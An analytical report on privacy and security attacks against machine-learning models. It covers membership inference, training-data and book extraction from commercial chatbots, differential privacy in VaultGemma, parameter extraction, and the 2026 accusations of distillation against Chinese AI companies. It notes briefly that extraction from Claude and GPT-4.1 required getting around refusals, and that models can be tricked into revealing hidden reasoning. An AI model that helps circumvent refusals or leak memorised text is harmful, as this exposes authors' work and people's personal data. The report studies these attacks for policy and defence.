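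No real attacker has the comparison model used here. With it, the attack reached an AUC of 0.767 on documents inserted once, but caught only 3.8 percent of the members at a 1 percent false-positive rate. With a refined score that allows for the noise in each document, it caught 8.8 percent. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99 percent of the documents flagged by the basic attack would be false alarms. Without a comparison model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

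Evidence of membership is much stronger for a whole collection than for a single document. When Banaei and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 documents, AUC rose to 0.990. A publisher could therefore have a good case where a person with one record has almost none. The publisher would, however, need similar documents that the model never saw, because the inserted documents also made the model better at predicting others from the same source. For scientific papers, this side effect was larger than the effect of membership itself.

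### Do large training sets hide each person?

Lohn expects a model trained on millions of people to reveal less about each of them than one trained on five. Duan and colleagues support this claim by attributing the weak attacks they saw to large training sets and few passes over the data. But Hayes and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that attack success did not decline steadily as the set grew. For a model with 140 million parameters, AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger sets.

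Membership inference works considerably better on records that a model has seen more often. AUC for one of Hayes and colleagues' models rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the attack identified 6 percent of the papers inserted once, 14 percent of those inserted twice, 41 percent of those inserted four times and 79 percent of those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough, since each is based on only about 100 pairs, but they still mean that a large data set may not protect someone whose details appear on many web pages.

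Unusual records are also more exposed than average. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research in which such records changed a model far more than ordinary ones did. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models leaked more when the training set stayed fixed, but not consistently when the amount of text grew with the model.

Dilution helps least in fine-tuning, when an organisation trains a finished language model further on its own records. The data set is then small, and the model often goes through it several times. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research in *Beyond Data Privacy* and concluded that membership inference is markedly more effective against fine-tuned models. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' records faces much the same risk as Lohn's diagnosis company.

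### Recovering the text itself

In December 2020, the month CSET published the primer, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues posted a paper on extracting training data from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. According to Du and colleagues, Carlini's team recovered large amounts of training data by repeatedly prompting the model with different openings. An attacker who does this must also tell memorised passages from invented ones, and can use membership inference to do so. False positives are a serious problem here because they lead the attacker to mistake invented text for a real record.

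Researchers usually test for extraction by taking 100 tokens of known training text, giving the model the first 50, and counting a success if it produces the next 50 exactly. This measures how much a model has memorised, but it assumes an attacker already has half the passage.

Later studies recovered far longer texts. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues used a short piece of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to reproduce nearly all of the book from Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose parameters Meta had released. Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this and give users less control. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They supplied a book's opening words and repeatedly asked for more. To avoid counting coincidences, they accepted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

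The best runs recovered 95.8 percent of the same Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Extraction required getting around refusals for Claude and GPT-4.1, but not for the other two. The settings differed between models, so the figures aren't a ranking. Most of the other experiments with books still in copyright recovered 10 percent or less.

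Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama was already known to have memorised, and copies of them circulate in several common training collections. Repetition is therefore a likely reason for the high rates, though the companies' training data isn't public. The rates are weak evidence of how likely a model is to reproduce a medical record that appears only once in its training data. But Du and colleagues cite studies in which language models revealed personal details, including names, addresses and phone numbers.

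### How membership inference can be weak when extraction is strong

Membership inference is mostly tested on typical text that a model saw once, which shifts its predictions only slightly. Extraction requires only a few passages that the model has memorized almost word for word. Membership inference can therefore fail on nearly all of a model's training documents even when the model can reproduce a famous book.

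Membership inference and extraction can expose different records, so a developer who tests for only one can easily miss the other kind of leak. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability; even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. However, a long enough extracted passage is excellent evidence of membership, because a model would almost never produce it by chance.

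### What differential privacy guarantees, and its price

An accusation of membership is one possible outcome of training a model and then attacking it, so differential privacy's limit of e^ε applies to it too. Practical versions add a small allowance, δ. It follows that

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a negligible δ, ε = 1 limits the true-positive rate to about 2.7 percent. Among the 100,000 candidates above, the attack would flag at most 27 members along with 990 other people. At ε = 8 the formula gives about 2,980 percent, which sets no limit because a rate cannot exceed 100 percent. An attack on a model with ε = 8 could still fail in practice, but the guarantee would not be the main reason.

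In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained entirely with differential privacy, with ε of at most 2. At that ε, a membership inference attack that wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members can correctly identify at most about 7.4 percent of members. They prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no memorised text, although every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some.

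The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. The training mixture could include a document up to seven times. For a sequence that appears twice, the limits multiply, and the cap at 1 percent false positives rises to about 55 percent. With three copies there is no useful cap. The formal protection is therefore weakest for repeated text, which models also memorise most easily.

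VaultGemma's privacy protection makes it less capable. It scored 11.24 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.75 percent. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a situation, the scores were 39.09 and 61.04 percent. Other differences in training may explain part of these gaps, but Sinha and colleagues themselves put VaultGemma about five years behind ordinary models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also reports that VaultGemma states more false facts than every ordinary Gemma model tested. A company building a competitive chatbot would be unlikely to accept these weaknesses, though one that needed a narrow tool for sensitive records might.

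### When is a trained model anonymous?

These measurements have a practical use in European law, because data protection rules don't apply to anonymous data. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. This assessment takes into account the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

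Lohn's diagnosis company could not meet this test by deleting its patient records alone. Showing that one simple attack has an average accuracy near 50 percent would not be good evidence either, since a few patients with rare conditions might still be easy to identify. The company would do better to report how many patients a strong attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate, and to test separately whether the model can reproduce any of their records.

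## Model extraction and the distillation of language models

An attacker can copy a model that its owner wants to keep private, even if the model was trained on no personal data. Lohn's source for this is a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues about small models whose parameters an attacker can calculate almost exactly. The disputes of 2026 are about very large language models. American companies and officials accuse Chinese companies of training their own models on those models' answers, which produces a much less exact copy.

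### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a simple model for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results to a fixed number called the intercept, and converts the total t into a confidence score p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−t), where t = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and so on for every feature.

An attacker can reverse the last step, because t = log(p / (1 − p)). Each score therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and intercept. Suppose a model has two features and the attacker sends three queries:

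| Input | Score p | Total t | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | b + w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | b + w₂ = −2, so w₂ = −2 |

The attacker now has the whole model and can compute its scores without querying the target. For the input (1, 1), t is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, so the score is 0.269. Extracting a model with d features takes d + 1 queries, because the model has d weights and one intercept.

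Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions trained on a range of data sets in this way. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every test input. At Google's prices, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries didn't depend on the size of the training set, so Lohn's point about large data sets doesn't apply to extraction.

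Larger models take more queries to copy. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, five per parameter, before the copy agreed with it on 99.96 percent of test inputs. Decision trees need a different method because their scores jump from one path to another instead of changing smoothly. The attacker treats the score as a label for a path, changes one feature at a time, and notes when the label changes. BigML also accepted queries with features left blank, which let the attacker find the tree's tests one by one from the top. Even with these incomplete queries, a tree trained on American tax data took 29,609 queries, well above the "few hundred or thousand" in the primer.

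### When the model returns only an answer

The obvious defence is to withhold the scores, which forces the attacker to search for inputs at which the answer changes. For logistic regressions with two possible answers, this took about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as when the scores were available. A rougher method needed only 827 queries to build a copy that agreed with the target more than 99 percent of the time. For small neural networks, 108,200 queries gave 99.16 percent agreement on test data. Tramèr and colleagues were unsure whether an attacker who made more queries than that would save any money compared with using the service honestly. Rounding the scores to two or three decimal places hindered the attacker less than withholding them.

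Lohn's advice to make answers less accurate therefore makes extraction harder but doesn't prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues did not test limits on the number of queries, but such limits would do little to protect a small logistic regression, since 41 queries is an ordinary amount of use.

The paper also gives an example of why differential privacy doesn't help against model extraction. A training method that ignores its data and sets every parameter to zero is perfectly private, but an attacker can still extract the parameters.

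### What an attacker can do with a copy

Lohn worries more about the attacks a copy makes possible than about the loss of the model. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the simplest face recognition model from the 2015 inversion study. With black-box access, inversion took about 20,600 queries per face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, after which the attacker could reconstruct every face without contacting the target again. The reconstructed faces looked the same as those from the original model. Copying takes about twice as many queries as inverting a single face directly, so it saves queries only for an attacker who wants several faces.

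A few kinds of model also store some of their training examples in their parameters. When Tramèr and colleagues copied such a model, trained on handwritten digits, the copy revealed individual digits from the training set. No commercial service offered that kind of model at the time.

A poor copy of a model may be enough for an evasion attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Nicolas Papernot and others in which substitute networks agreed with the target only about 80 percent of the time, yet inputs designed to fool the substitute still fooled the target with high probability. Lohn is right that extraction helps with other attacks, but some of those attacks require less than the "close facsimile" the primer describes.

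### Calculation, imitation and intrusion

People use "stealing a model" for three different acts. An attacker may calculate the model's parameters, usually called weights, from its answers, as Tramèr and colleagues did. A competitor may use distillation, which means training a different model to behave similarly. The new model's weights need not resemble the target's. An intruder or a dishonest employee may copy the file that holds the weights.

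Researchers have so far been able to calculate only a small part of any large commercial language model from its outputs. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered the last layer of some production models through their public interfaces, but not the earlier layers, which perform most of the computation. The last layer uses only multiplication and addition to turn a fairly short internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The long lists of scores therefore follow a pattern that reveals the length of the internal list and, up to a change of coordinates, the layer's parameters. Providers responded by restricting the interface features that let customers reconstruct so many scores.

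Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) distinguishes distillation from theft of a model's weights. Toner, who testified on April 22 as interim executive director of CSET, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company. The file for a leading model is probably several terabytes in size, so stealing it is difficult but possible. A thief could then run the model, modify it and build on it without the team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but a competitor that uses it still has to build and train a model.

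The vocabulary blurs the distinction. The main bill before Congress has "model theft" in its title and, as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* points out, calls distillation "model extraction attacks". Someone who had read the primer first might reasonably take the bill to mean that a close copy of Claude is running in Beijing.

### How distillation works

Google researchers developed the original distillation technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, to transfer what a large model had learned to a smaller one. Companies still do this with their own models. Google, for instance, distills its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. With language models, distillation usually means prompting a strong model and training another model on its answers.

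CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank that favours a strong response, says the stronger model can write new examples, show its reasoning step by step, or remove errors from data the developer already has. It can also grade the weaker model's attempts at a problem, so that training rewards the good ones. Grading is especially useful for tasks such as translating a large program into another programming language, where checking the result takes nearly as much skill as producing it.

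None of these uses requires access to the weights, and each lets the developer choose which skills to improve. The resulting model may come close to the stronger model at coding but remain well behind it on other tasks.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three in the West, accounted for about 1 percent of the total.

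Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, account data and reports from other companies. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic's description of the evidence is fairly detailed, but it did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused.

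In June, Anthropic made a larger allegation in a letter to two senators, which Reuters saw. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

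Some support comes from inside China, though it does not confirm any particular campaign. CNAS cites a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that adversarial distillation was widespread, and a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts".

It is less clear whether any of this is legally theft. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI treated the distillation they detected as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter. Toner thought that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets improperly. Johnson notes that the ownership of data in AI systems is itself disputed. For example, researchers have recovered copyrighted books from American models.

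### How much did Chinese companies gain?

Toner told the senators that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that public information did not show how much it had helped them. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they stayed close behind American companies. Chinese researchers were also innovating, and American companies were losing secrets in other ways. In 2023, for example, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology.

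In September, three American security agencies made stronger claims in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. The agencies wrote five months after Toner and may have had intelligence that she did not.

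The volume of queries can't settle the disagreement. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It argues that even divided among the three companies, this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens thought to have been in one of the data sets behind DeepSeek's R1 model. But the companies' shares were very unequal. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they contained roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than that one data set. The comparison works much better for MiniMax, which had a far larger share.

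Properly measuring the effect of distillation would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS acknowledges that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take. It relies partly on the inference that successful companies would not go to so much trouble for nothing. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it gives little indication of how much. Just Security reports that Chris Meserole, who heads an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Since "helped" does not specify how much, his testimony is also consistent with Toner's view.

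### Sanctions, export controls and the bills in Congress

On April 23, the day after Toner testified, the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. The memorandum outlined plans to help American companies and hold the foreign entities accountable.

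The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would go further. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require the government to assess these attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and it would give officials the power to impose sanctions. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the cost at $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

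A more modest bipartisan bill, proposed in October, would have NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together on cyber defence, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

Supporters of tougher measures, including Hansen and IAPS, also want the government to use, or consider using, the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign organisations on it. Their case is that terms of service do little to restrain a company that American courts can't readily reach. Osmonbekov (2026) also reported in Fortune that existing export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. New powers would have little effect if officials didn't use them, however, and Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting DeepSeek because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with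 Beijing, even though a government committee had found the company to be a security risk.

Anthropic and CNAS also differ somewhat on what distillation means for the controls on advanced chips. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because companies need chips to exploit what they extract. CNAS emphasises that American data centres generate the answers, which spares China's limited supply of chips. Both can be true, since a company needs its own chips to train on the answers but not to produce them. If CNAS is right about the size of the saving, though, chip controls alone will achieve less than their supporters hope.

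Toner warned against measures aimed only at distillation, which could make American products harder to use or draw staff away from detecting cyberattacks, but she did not oppose action against distillation. Some supporters of H.R. 8283 share part of this concern. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, wants the bill changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

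### Why query limits are hard to use

As a defence, Lohn proposed limiting how often customers can use a model, but the 2026 figures show the weakness of such limits. The Alibaba campaign, as Anthropic described it, averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day. Some accounts were surely much busier than others, but a limit low enough to stop the average account would also stop many paying customers. The attacker could get around a higher limit by opening more accounts.

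Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. One request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Many American companies also hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, although CNAS notes that attackers can sometimes trick a model into revealing it. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This refines Lohn's suggestion to reduce accuracy and, if it worked, would avoid much of the harm to customers.

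Toner expects many of these detection measures to flag legitimate users, and an attacker who spreads queries across several providers shows each one only part of the pattern. Toner wants the Justice Department to clarify that companies can share warnings without breaking antitrust law. A bipartisan bill backed by Congressman Whitesides's office would authorise more such sharing.

Sharing may still conflict with promises to customers. Amazon, which sells access to other companies' models, promises not to pass users' inputs or the models' outputs to the developers. That protects a hospital or law firm that sends confidential text to Claude through Amazon, but it may also keep Anthropic from noticing a distillation campaign there.
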